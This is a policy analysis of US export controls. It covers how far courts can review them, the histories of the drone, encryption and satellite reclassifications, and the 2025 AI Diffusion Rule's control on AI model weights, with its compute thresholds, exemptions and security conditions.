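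BIS took a more formal approach later in 2025. On September 30 it published a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies. In November a second rule, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), suspended those amendments until November 9, 2026. The suspended text has no legal force during that period, so exporters do not have to rely on officials choosing not to enforce it. They also know when the suspension is due to end.

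### What courts can still decide

Because of the exemption in section 4821, a company cannot use the APA to argue that a Commerce control is arbitrary or badly explained. It can still claim that the control violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or by depriving the company of property without due process, or that Commerce exceeded the power Congress gave it (acted *ultra vires*). The EAR include a procedure for protecting national security information when an agency action is under judicial review, so BIS expects some cases to reach a judge.

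A claim that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers is hard to win. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. heard one from Changji Esquel Textile, a Chinese company that Commerce had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The court agreed that the Export Control Reform Act rules out ordinary claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. It was willing to review this claim, but the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific statutory prohibition. The court thought the company was unlikely to show this and refused to suspend the listing.

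A challenger might use several limits in ECRA. Commerce may use its authority only to further "all of the objectives" that Congress listed in the U.S. Code, but those are broad and include controlling the release of critical technologies to foreigners in any type of transaction. Section 4817 is more specific, because its interim controls apply to technology that the agencies have identified through their joint process, which must include public comment. A company could argue that Commerce may not send it a letter under that section until the process has taken place. The government could reply that the section expressly allows interim controls by "informing a person", and that Congress probably would not have called them interim if they had to wait for the full procedure.

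The clearest prohibition is in a 1977 law on emergency economic powers, which, as amended, bars the President from using those powers to restrict "informational materials". The EAR in general have no such limit, as the *Harvard Law Review* essay notes, but section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that section to control any technology described in the 1977 law's exemptions. One of Anthropic's customers raised the informational-materials argument in a suit it filed on June 23, 2026, and also claimed that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Whether an AI model counts as informational material is an open question.

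### Arguments over wide discretion

The argument for letting officials act alone is that they can move quickly and keep their reasons secret. A buyer who reads a proposed control can place orders before it takes effect. A public explanation can reveal which companies an intelligence service is watching or, with software, how to exploit the flaw that prompted the control. Ordinary procedure can also take too long, as the slow start of section 4817 suggests. A process that takes two years to define "emerging" will not help if a model is suddenly found to be dangerous. Officials who act alone will sometimes make hasty mistakes, but they can also correct them quickly.

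Critics answer that officials need comments to get a boundary right. State fixed its antenna entry because a member of the public read it closely. A control imposed by letter gets no such scrutiny, and courts won't provide it if they can't consider whether the control is reasonable. State also conceded in its August 2025 rule that it did not know how widely available the affected items were worldwide. That availability helps determine whether a tier works, and foreign competitors and customers often know more about it.

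The two sides disagree less about urgent cases than they seem to. The 2020 software control took effect immediately, and BIS published its criteria the same day and asked for comments afterwards. An emergency can therefore justify skipping the proposal stage, but keeping a letter secret requires another reason, such as protecting an intelligence source. A secret letter is also easier to defend if it has an expiry date and a public rule follows.

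Wide discretion also has drawbacks for the officials who use it. If they can impose a control without a hearing, their successors can remove it the same way. Companies know this, so they may put off expensive compliance work for a rule they expect to disappear, or hesitate to invest in a market that the government can close with one letter.

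## Three earlier reclassifications: drones, encryption and satellites

A reclassification can last in three senses. The legal text lasts if the list entry, the rule or the official reading of it stays as officials changed it. The licensing practice lasts if officials keep granting or refusing licenses as they did when the change was new. The effects last if the goods, skills and rival companies that the change produced remain, whatever happens to the rule. A change can last in one sense but not another. For example, Commerce still lists encryption software as a controlled item, although almost anyone has been able to export ordinary encryption products since 2000.

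Loosening a control is also harder to undo than tightening one. Officials can lift a restriction one day and reimpose it the next, but the new restriction covers only what has not yet been exported. They lose only part of their control over hardware, because a foreign air force that flies American drones needs American spare parts, software updates and weapons for as long as it flies them. This gives Washington some influence over it. An engineer who has learned how to build a drone needs nothing more from the United States. Files are the hardest to control after export, because nobody can count the copies or recall them.

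Tightening export controls also has lasting effects, because foreign suppliers that gain from American refusals remain in the market after the United States reverses its policy. The drone, encryption and satellite cases all show some of this.

### Drones

Since 2017 the United States has tried to exempt its large drones from the strong presumption of denial that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) applies to Category I items. It first asked the other members to change the rules. When they did not agree, it left the Category I boundary in place and unilaterally changed how it treats the drones within it.

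According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials presented a white paper in 2017 and, in March 2018, a proposal to give Category II treatment to drones below a certain maximum speed. It included a method for determining a drone's speed, which the regime's list lacks, and a definition of "cruise missile", since cruise missiles were to stay in Category I. A revised version went to the members' meeting in Auckland in October 2019, but members reached no consensus on that either, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021).

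On July 24, 2020, the Trump administration went ahead without them. It would "invoke its national discretion" and treat selected Category I drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II, according to the State Department's *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (2020). The two American drones most likely to benefit were well under that limit. General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper flies at just under 260 knots (about 480 kilometers per hour) and Northrop Grumman's RQ-4 Global Hawk at around 340 knots (630), according to FlightGlobal. Speed is a reasonable proxy for danger because a slow aircraft is a poor substitute for a cruise missile, but the Congressional Research Service considered the effect of a speed limit on the spread of weapons of mass destruction unclear.

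BIS wrote the change into its regulations on January 12, 2021, eight days before President Biden took office. Exporters of these drones still needed a license, but officials would review each application case by case unless the drone was meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction or might end up with someone who would use it that way. BIS expected only about 20 more applications a year, partly because American companies made few civil drones of that size. The State Department handled the more important sales, which were military.

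The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added to it in its last weeks. National Security Memorandum 28, signed on January 3, 2025, gave officials more room to approve certain Category I drones, military missiles and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025). It still ruled out the transfer of complete factories, and the United States would generally still not help countries outside the regime acquire Category I military missiles. Van Diepen, in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, counts four ways the memorandum relaxed a policy dating from September 1993. Under the old policy, for instance, the United States had generally helped regime members only with military missile programs it already supported before 1987, which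 were the French and British ones.

The second Trump administration then dropped the speed limit. Tom Karako, a missile-defense specialist, called the 2020 policy "a halfway house" in the CSIS discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025). On September 15, 2025, the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the department had told the main congressional committees twelve days earlier. Officials now weigh each sale under the general policy on conventional arms transfers, which considers nonproliferation and human rights, among other factors. The new policy did not change any entry on the Munitions List (National Law Review, *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy*, 2025). Companies that sell drones directly still need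 a license, but they are more likely to get one.

In January 2026 BIS eased its controls on smaller civil drones (Federal Register, 2026). Drones that can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour no longer need a license for most Wassenaar countries. Some long-range cargo drones and crop sprayers can go to close allies under a license exception, but only if they fall short of Category I. The 1987 boundary has survived all of these changes. Moving it would take the agreement of 35 governments, but each government can decide how strictly to apply the "strong presumption".

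### Did the looser drone policy achieve its aims?

Supporters of the change argue that the old policy stopped American sales without stopping the spread of drones. *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (Dent and Rumley, 2025) lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Iraq as American partners that bought Chinese drones. Some partners have also worked with Beijing on making drones, so the refusals may have helped create new producers. Supporters add that precision guidance has made drones useful without a nuclear warhead, and that a drone that lands and flies again is more like an airplane than a missile. Washington can refuse to sell an F-16 to an untrustworthy government without an international presumption against F-16 sales, and it could do the same with drones.

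Opponents worry that other governments will use the same argument. Members keep to the regime partly because the others do. If the United States can use its national discretion to help its drone makers, another member can use the same discretion to sell missile technology to a government that Washington fears. Van Diepen, a former acting assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could legitimize one for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Seven years later the Biden memorandum extended the new flexibility to some missiles. Biden's officials gave their own reasons for this, including the defense partnership with Australia and Britain, so the drone policy may not have caused the change, but it did make it harder to argue that the limits on Category I missiles could not be relaxed.

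The decision also drew a humanitarian objection from Senator Bob Menendez, who predicted in 2020 that it would put some of the deadliest American weapons in the hands of human rights abusers (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). The likely buyers included Saudi Arabia and the UAE, whose air strikes had killed civilians in Yemen.

For several years the hopes and fears went largely unrealized. The first big test was a possible sale to the UAE of 18 MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, which the State Department approved in November 2020 at an estimated $2.97 billion, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *United Arab Emirates MQ-9B Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2020). The two governments finalized letters of agreement on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, according to the UAE Embassy's *Statement on Letters of Agreement for UAE Defense Package*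 (2021). The package also included F-35 fighters, and in December 2021 the UAE suspended talks because of the conditions Washington attached to the jets. More than five years after the approval, the UAE had not placed a firm order for the drones, according to FlightGlobal's *GA-ASI, Calidus sign UAE co-production pact for MQ-9B, Gambit*. The pact in that title is a memorandum about possibly building the drone in the UAE.

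The wider figures look similar. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington defense think tank, records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or five or six sales. CNAS found that the United States had rarely exported armed drones even after July 2020.

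The regime is a weak explanation for Turkey's rise, though CNAS blames it for the rise of both China and Turkey. Turkey is a member, and its best seller, the Bayraktar TB2, carries only about 150 kilograms, so it was never in Category I. The United States could have sold a drone like that without reinterpreting the regime. In 2020, Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, predicted that the new policy would win little business because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones. CNAS also attributes Turkey's success to short delivery times and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

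Sales of the large American drones have picked up since. Washington approved eight MQ-9Bs for Qatar in March 2025, before the latest change of policy. Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring, and the September decision was meant to clear the way for them, according to Al-Monitor's *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025). By July 2026 General Atomics had signed $12 billion of MQ-9B deals, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. Little of that total can be credited with confidence to the new policies. Britain flies the MQ-9B and belongs to the regime, and the United States was already exporting Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. India signed for 31 in October 2024, but Washington had already cleared an earlier version for it in 2017.

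The text of the 2020 drone policy lasted well, but the policy took years to have much effect because changing the review policy removed only one obstacle to sales. The two governments still had to agree on price and conditions, and Congress could still object. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has considered a bill to abolish the presumption of denial by law, which, unlike the current policy, would bind later administrations.

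### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were armies, spies and embassies, and the State Department controlled encryption products as munitions. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed encryption too, and soon so did anyone who wanted to send a credit card number over the web.

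In practice State drew the boundary by key length. From 1992 companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit keys, but needed individual licenses for most stronger products. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version at home and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

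Keys short enough for the government to allow abroad were soon too short to protect foreign customers, and those customers knew it. In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by Netscape's export browser. He did it in eight days by trying keys on about 120 ordinary workstations. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

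President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list with Executive Order 13026 of November 15, 1996, and Commerce published its rule on December 30. The move itself loosened controls only modestly. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that would let the police obtain a spare key. Stronger products still generally needed a license.

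Clinton also attached two conditions that matter for software of any kind. Commerce did not have to relax a control because foreign companies sold something comparable, which removed the exporters' best argument. The government would also control encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it conveyed, so the usual exemption for published material would not apply. Printed books were still exempt, so an American could mail a book of encryption source code to Germany but needed a license to put the same text on a website. In 1997 volunteers in Europe exploited this by scanning printed volumes of the source code for PGP, a popular encryption program, and rebuilding the program from the pages. Earlier versions had already been circulating abroad since 1991.

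Two professors challenged the controls in court. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley, and the State Department told him he would need a license to publish it. He sued in 1995. On May 6, 1999, a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favor. The judges held that source code can be a form of expression, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it let officials decide who could publish code without firm deadlines or proper court review. The full court withdrew that opinion in September to rehear the case. After the government relaxed its rules the following January, the court sent the case back without deciding it.

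Peter Junger taught computer law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license but would need one for most of the programs in electronic form. On April 4, 2000, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the controls were constitutional, and it too sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new rules. No appeals ruling that struck down the encryption controls still stands, though people often cite the two cases as having done so. Both cases also concerned source code, which people can read, so they leave open how a court would treat compiled programs or a file of numbers such as a model's weights.

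The main relaxation of encryption controls was a Commerce Department rule of January 14, 2000. After one government technical review, companies could sell retail encryption products of any key length to nearly anyone outside a few countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they told Commerce where it was.

Several pressures pushed the administration to give way, and it is hard to say which mattered most. It announced the change in September 1999, four months after the panel had ruled for Bernstein, and it may have wanted to avoid a final defeat. More than half the members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls by law. Strong encryption was also available abroad, a factor that officials had insisted in 1996 should not count. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington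 University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms.

Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for a law guaranteeing the government access to encrypted messages. He dropped the idea within weeks, and Commerce did not bring back the old export limits.

The remaining encryption rules are oddly strict on paper. Encryption is still a separate reason for control on the Commerce list. Under the January 2026 drone rule, a license exception now covers some missile-controlled drones but still excludes anything that Commerce controls as an encryption item, according to the Federal Register. In practice, most encryption leaves the country under other exceptions with few requirements. The old export tier also left a security flaw. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak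 keys that companies had once built for export, 15 years after American officials abandoned that tier, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

### Satellites

Communications satellites moved from State to Commerce control in the same year as encryption, but Congress sent them back within three years. In 1988 the Reagan administration had agreed to let American-built satellites launch on cheap Chinese rockets. Commerce already controlled some satellites when Clinton decided in March 1996 to transfer the remaining commercial communications satellites. Commerce and State published the rules that October and November.

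A month before Clinton's decision, a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite from the American manufacturer Space Systems/Loral had veered off course seconds after launch and crashed near a village. Insurers wanted an independent review. Engineers from Loral and Hughes, another American satellite maker, took part in one and passed findings to the Chinese without a license. The know-how that keeps a satellite launcher on course also helps a ballistic missile. When the press reported a criminal investigation in 1998, the story was politically useful to the Republican Congress because Loral's chairman was one of the largest donors to Clinton's party. A House committee under Representative Christopher Cox later concluded that the companies had helped China make its rockets more reliable. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner Boeing settled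 for $32 million in 2003.

Congress acted before the committee finished. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for 1999 moved all satellites and related items from the Commerce list back to the Munitions List, effective March 15, 1999. Clinton signed the act on October 17, 1998, despite objecting to the provision. Practice had begun to change by February 1999, when the administration refused Hughes a license for a $450 million satellite for a Chinese-backed mobile phone venture.

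The law did not distinguish satellites by capability. A television satellite that any broadcaster could order from a European manufacturer now needed the same kind of license as military hardware, and so did many of its small parts. Officials could not change this because Congress had written the classification into law.

The French company Alcatel responded to the controls by advertising a satellite without controlled American parts, and one of them flew on a Chinese rocket in 2005. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, stopped offering the design in 2013 after American investigators found that it did contain such parts. By industry estimates, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to around two-fifths in the following decade. Export controls cannot account for the whole decline, because the telecommunications crash of 2000 to 2002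 wiped out many orders and European governments were supporting their own manufacturers. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies attributed about $2.35 billion of lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 to the controls. This measures the effect of the controls more directly than market share does, but the companies had an incentive to overstate their losses.

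Returning satellites to Commerce Department control took five years. In the defense act for 2010, Congress ordered the Defense and State Departments to study the risks of moving satellites off the Munitions List. The departments reported in April 2012 that most communications satellites, and some less capable remote-sensing ones, could move without harm to national security. In December 2012 Congress passed another defense act, which Obama signed on January 2, 2013. Its section 1261 gave the President back the power to decide whether to move them. State and Commerce published their rules in May 2014, and the change took effect on November 10, 2014.

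The 2012 law only partly restored the position of 1996. Congress kept a ban on exporting satellites to China or launching them there, which the President can waive case by case, and applied the same ban to North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. American companies got their other customers back, but the launches from China that had caused the trouble remained restricted. American-built satellites had stopped flying on Chinese rockets in 1999.

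### Why some changes lasted

| Change | Instrument | Who reversed it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower Category I drones treated as Category II, 2020 | Policy announcement; Commerce rule of January 2021 for civil drones | Nobody. Biden kept it, and Trump widened it for military drones in 2025 | More than 6 years so far |
| Commercial encryption moved to Commerce, 1996 | Executive order and Commerce rule | Nobody | 30 years so far |
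| Most limits on encryption exports lifted, 2000 | Commerce rule | Nobody | Nearly 27 years so far |
| Communications satellites moved to Commerce, 1996 | Presidential decision; Commerce and State rules | Congress, by statute | Less than 2½ years |
| Satellites returned to the Munitions List, 1999 | Statute | Congress, by a later statute, and then State and Commerce by rule | 15 years and 8 months |

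A reclassification can last without a statute, because the most durable change in the table rests on an executive order and ordinary rules. A statute does make a change slower to reverse. The Obama administration wanted to undo the satellite law and still needed most of six years.

Changes of president explain even less. The drone policy survived two of them, and encryption policy has survived five. The one quick reversal, on satellites, came from a Congress controlled by the other party while the president who had made the change was still in office. Congress therefore seems to matter at least as much as the next presidential election to whether an executive reclassification lasts. Industry support doesn't guarantee that it will last either, since the satellite makers were rich and well connected and their connections hurt them in 1998.

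Congress tightened satellite controls after a rocket crash but left encryption controls alone after September 2001, when it had a far stronger reason to act. This suggests that the satellite decision wasn't just unlucky, and that a scandal wouldn't have been enough to reverse the encryption decision. A better explanation is that new restrictions could still control much of the satellite trade but little of the spread of encryption. In 1998 a handful of American companies built the satellites that worried Congress, and each one had to travel to a Chinese launch site, so a ban was bound to work at least on those. By 2001 strong encryption code was all over the internet and foreign companies were selling it, so new limits would have fallen mainly on American vendors and their customers. If this is right, once a government lets a company publish a model's weights, its successors can't usefully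 reverse that decision, but they could easily withdraw permission to sell access to a model that stays on the company's computers.

A weakness of this explanation is that encryption also had far more supporters by 2001. Banks and online shops depended on it and might have defended it even if the code had not spread. The two causes are hard to separate because the ease of copying software produced both. The drone case does little to settle the question. Because there are rival sellers, returning to the old policy would recover little control, which fits the explanation, but nobody has yet had a strong reason to demand a return. A notorious strike by a buyer that got its drones under the new policy would be a better test than four quiet years under Biden.

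The sample also provides little evidence about how long a new restriction lasts when the executive imposes it alone, which is the kind of change that matters most for AI models. Every executive decision in the table loosened a control, and the only tightening came from Congress.

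## Model weights as a listed item: the 2025 rule

In January 2025, an administration with a week left in office imposed the AI Diffusion Rule on its own authority. Most of the rule, published as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), concerned chips. It listed favored countries and capped computing power for most others. It also added ECCN 4E091, the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*.

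BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model for outsiders to reproduce. Researchers often publish the basic designs, and competitors can often work out the supporting code, but producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. The safeguards that stop a model from helping to build a weapon are also easier to remove for someone who has the weights than for a customer who can only send the model questions.

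### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights, which it called "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The count included fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but not collecting and preparing data.

BIS gave a worked formula for the simplest kind of network layer. If the layer has N weights, each piece of training data takes 2N operations to pass forward through it and 4N to pass the correction back, so a run over D pieces takes 6ND operations. By the same arithmetic, training a model with a trillion weights, all used at every step, on 20 trillion pieces of text would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

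BIS wrote a rule to stop developers from staying below the threshold by training a small model on text generated by a large one. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the operations spent on training it too. A model trained with only 4 × 10^25 operations could therefore exceed the threshold if a third of its data came from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26.

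The rule exempted published weights, however much computing power was used to train them. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published technology, and BIS kept to that practice.

Some closed models were exempt too. BIS reasoned that nobody had reason to steal a model weaker than one they could download, so the entry left out closed models trained with less computing power than the strongest published model. The published model's computing power was counted as the number of operations a developer would need to match its scores on "widely used benchmarks" with the most efficient published training methods, rather than the number actually used to train it. BIS did not name the benchmarks. Developers could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, or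 they could ask BIS for a ruling.

The last exemption covered companies that adapted a published model and kept the result private, as long as they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, and a summary on Mondaq gives 10^25 and 10 percent, but the figures in the entry itself are binding. It is less clear what the 25 percent is a share of, because the entry refers to the operations "defined in Note 2" and has two notes numbered 2. One would make it a share of the model's own training operations, and the other a share of the number needed to match the strongest published model.

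The control also covered weights trained abroad. BIS treated a foreign data center as a factory and its chips as a major component of that factory, so weights produced in a data center with US-controlled chips were subject to US rules. For example, an Indian company that used such chips to train a closed model in India with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a US license to give the weights to another Indian company, and officials would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The company could have published the weights worldwide, including in China, without a license.

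### Sorting four models

Suppose the strongest published model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and no published method could match it with fewer. Later, another company publishes a stronger model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match. The table shows how ECCN 4E091 would have applied to four invented models before and after that release.

| Model | Training operations | Before the release | After the release |
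|---|---|---|---|
| A: closed, American | 6 × 10^25 | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| B: closed, American | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| C: closed, made by fine-tuning the first published model | 9 × 10^25, plus 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| D: closed, French, trained in France on American chips | 5 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

Model A stays below 10^26 operations. Model C reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26, but its fine-tuning is within the allowance. With 4 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, it would have been a controlled item from the start.

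Model B leaves the list on the day the stronger open model appears, although nobody has changed Model B or the regulation. Model D stays on the list until someone publishes a model that takes more than 5 × 10^26 operations to match. The boundary could only rise. BIS would not have lowered it even if a researcher had later published a way to train the same models with half as many operations, because developers needed to be certain that an exempt model would stay exempt.

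Tying the threshold to open models addressed a problem with other control lists, whose thresholds go out of date while officials negotiate. But it also made the reach of the American control depend on what other companies, many of them Chinese, decided to publish. In July 2026, American government testers judged an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier, according to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a legal note on Mondaq. With a gap of that size, each new American model would have stayed on the list for perhaps half a year. This is a rough estimate, because the rule compared training operations, not release dates. A closed model that was better than every open one could therefore still have dropped off the list if its developer had trained it unusually efficiently.

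### Who could receive the weights

The license requirement applied to every country, including Britain and Canada, but a license exception removed most of its effect among close allies. The exception covered companies whose headquarters and ultimate parent were both in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. These companies could receive controlled weights and store them anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, if the facility met certain security conditions.

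Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore were not on the list. Officials would presume denial if a company based in one of them applied for a copy. The company could still use the same model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on remote access to finished models. A bank in São Paulo, for example, could have used the best American model remotely but probably would not have been allowed to run it on its own servers.

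The security conditions were demanding. They included:

- yearly certification by an outside assessor against a strict federal standard for cloud services
- no windows in the server area, and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response
- storage of the weights on devices that no other organization used
- vetting of staff, with anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a D:5 country excluded from unescorted access
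- a program to detect insiders who might steal or misuse the weights

The most technical condition limited how fast data could leave. Operators had to review every interface with direct or indirect access to the weights, work out the output rate it needed, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights through the interface within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed set of functions. For a model with 2.8 terabytes of weights, the size of Kimi K3, the six-month limit is about 180 kilobytes per second. A home internet connection is usually much faster than that, so this restriction would have applied to almost any ordinary link to the machines holding the weights.

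### Could BIS have enforced it?

Customs officers can inspect a crate of chips, but they can't see a file leave the country. Sending 2.8 terabytes takes only a little over six hours at one gigabit per second. BIS also had no independent way to know how many operations had been used to train a closed model, so it would have depended largely on what developers told it.

Even so, the license requirement would probably have worked about as well against lawful business as other controls on technology. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and they are large, well known and careful about their legal position. They also have a commercial reason to guard their weights, and BIS thought that developers already held the most advanced ones closely. An open sale or a partnership with a foreign company would have been hard to hide for long.

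BIS had less power over foreign developers. It could penalize a French or Indian company that ignored the rule, mainly by cutting off its supply of chips, but only if it learned of the violation. It also tried to enlist cloud providers. Before helping to train a controlled model for a customer whose parent was outside the favored countries, an American provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights. If so, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer to apply. A provider that did nothing risked liability for helping with a violation.

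The rule largely did not restrict access by a company's own staff. AI laboratories employ many foreign nationals, and showing them the weights would normally have been a deemed export. BIS therefore waived the license requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the favored countries. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of a California laboratory could have worked with the weights without a license. Requiring a license for each new foreign employee would probably have been worse, because laboratories would have lost time or people while waiting for permission. But the waiver left laboratories to deal with the risk that an insider would steal a copy.

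Theft is the rule's most serious limit, because license requirements do not stop thieves. BIS acknowledged that someone who steals weights can copy them and send them anywhere at once. The damage from stealing hardware is roughly proportional to the amount taken, but a single theft of weights is enough to lose control of them permanently.

BIS responded by limiting the number of places where weights could be stolen and making each one more secure. The number matters because each site adds risk. Suppose a thief has a 2 percent chance each year of succeeding at any one site, and the sites are independent. With ten sites, the risk of at least one theft is about 13 percent over eight months, 18 percent over a year and 64 percent over five years. Nobody knows the real probability, which must be higher for a determined intelligence service. But the calculation suggests that a control on weights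 is better suited to delay than to permanent denial. The exemption for models behind the open frontier fits that aim, because BIS needed a developer to keep a model secret only until something as good was free to download.

However, the conditions applied only to weights that went abroad under the exception and to companies that wanted special status for buying chips. A developer that kept its weights in the United States and did not seek that status had no security standard to meet under this rule. This was a large gap, because American laboratories held most of the weights that a foreign service would want to steal. An export license is the wrong instrument for securing weights that stay in the country.

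### The case for the rule and the objections to it

BIS mainly argued that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of an advanced model. It therefore wanted officials to examine each transfer outside the favored countries, starting from a presumption of denial. A staged release would also give the government time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before copies spread.

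The obvious objection to these controls is that the exemption for published weights undercut them. A developer needed a license to send one copy to a hospital in Warsaw, but could publish the weights for everyone, including terrorists. BIS replied that it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that open models were behind closed ones. It also valued open models, which small research groups use to study safety and cyberdefense, small companies use to build products such as translation tools, and governments can test directly. BIS said only that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that the government would keep watching. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in January 2025. If an open model had become the most dangerous one available, though, the rule would have stopped controlling its closed equivalents. This made sense, because controlling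 them would no longer have protected anyone, but it shows how much the rule relied on developers choosing not to publish.

Several prominent American technology companies objected that the rule as a whole would hamper American business without dealing with the security problem, according to Mondaq. Others predicted it would weaken the country's competitive position. But some AI companies supported it, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) describes a debate among industry leaders that began almost as soon as BIS issued the rule.

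The rule's defenders have a stronger reply on weights than on chips. Only a handful of models were likely to exceed the threshold, and American developers could still serve foreign customers over the internet and store weights in their own secure data centers in most of the world. The rule would have burdened customers outside the favored countries who needed a private copy, such as a government that did not want to send its data to an American company, and the developers who hoped to sell to them. These customers could have turned to an open model from China, but it is hard to say how many would have, because the rule never took practical effect.

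The diplomatic objection was that the rule divided friendly countries into two classes. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it cited resentment among countries given "second-tier" status, along with the burden on industry and the harm to innovation, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The complaint was mostly about the chip caps, but the same list determined who could receive weights. BIS had chosen the 18 places because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced models in ways that served common interests. That is a defensible description of the countries on the list, but it is harder to explain to Poland, a NATO ally, why it was left off.

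### From January 2025 to November 2026

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register on January 15. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, and the main security conditions would have applied only from January 15, 2026, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

On May 13, 2025, two days before the first deadline, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Mondaq reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The announcement was a press release and did not amend the regulations, so ECCN 4E091 stayed on the Commerce Control List. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO that November whether the press release was itself a rule. If it was, Commerce was required to submit it to Congress.

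BIS was slow to rescind the Diffusion Rule. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The government's regulatory agenda had said this rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with a simpler framework. BIS withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported that on May 31 the bureau had to issue guidance that the enforcement pause did not cover its older chip controls. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule only on November 19, 2026, when it published its rule on rented computing power. It said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

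BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it 18 months later, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Many accounts mistakenly put the rescission in May 2025. Cassidy Levy Kent wrote that month that BIS had "rescinded" the rule, and the National Law Review still dated the rescission to 2025 in its commentary on the November 2026 rule. BIS adds to the confusion in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, which describes the 2026 changes as formalizing a rescission "announced in May 2025".

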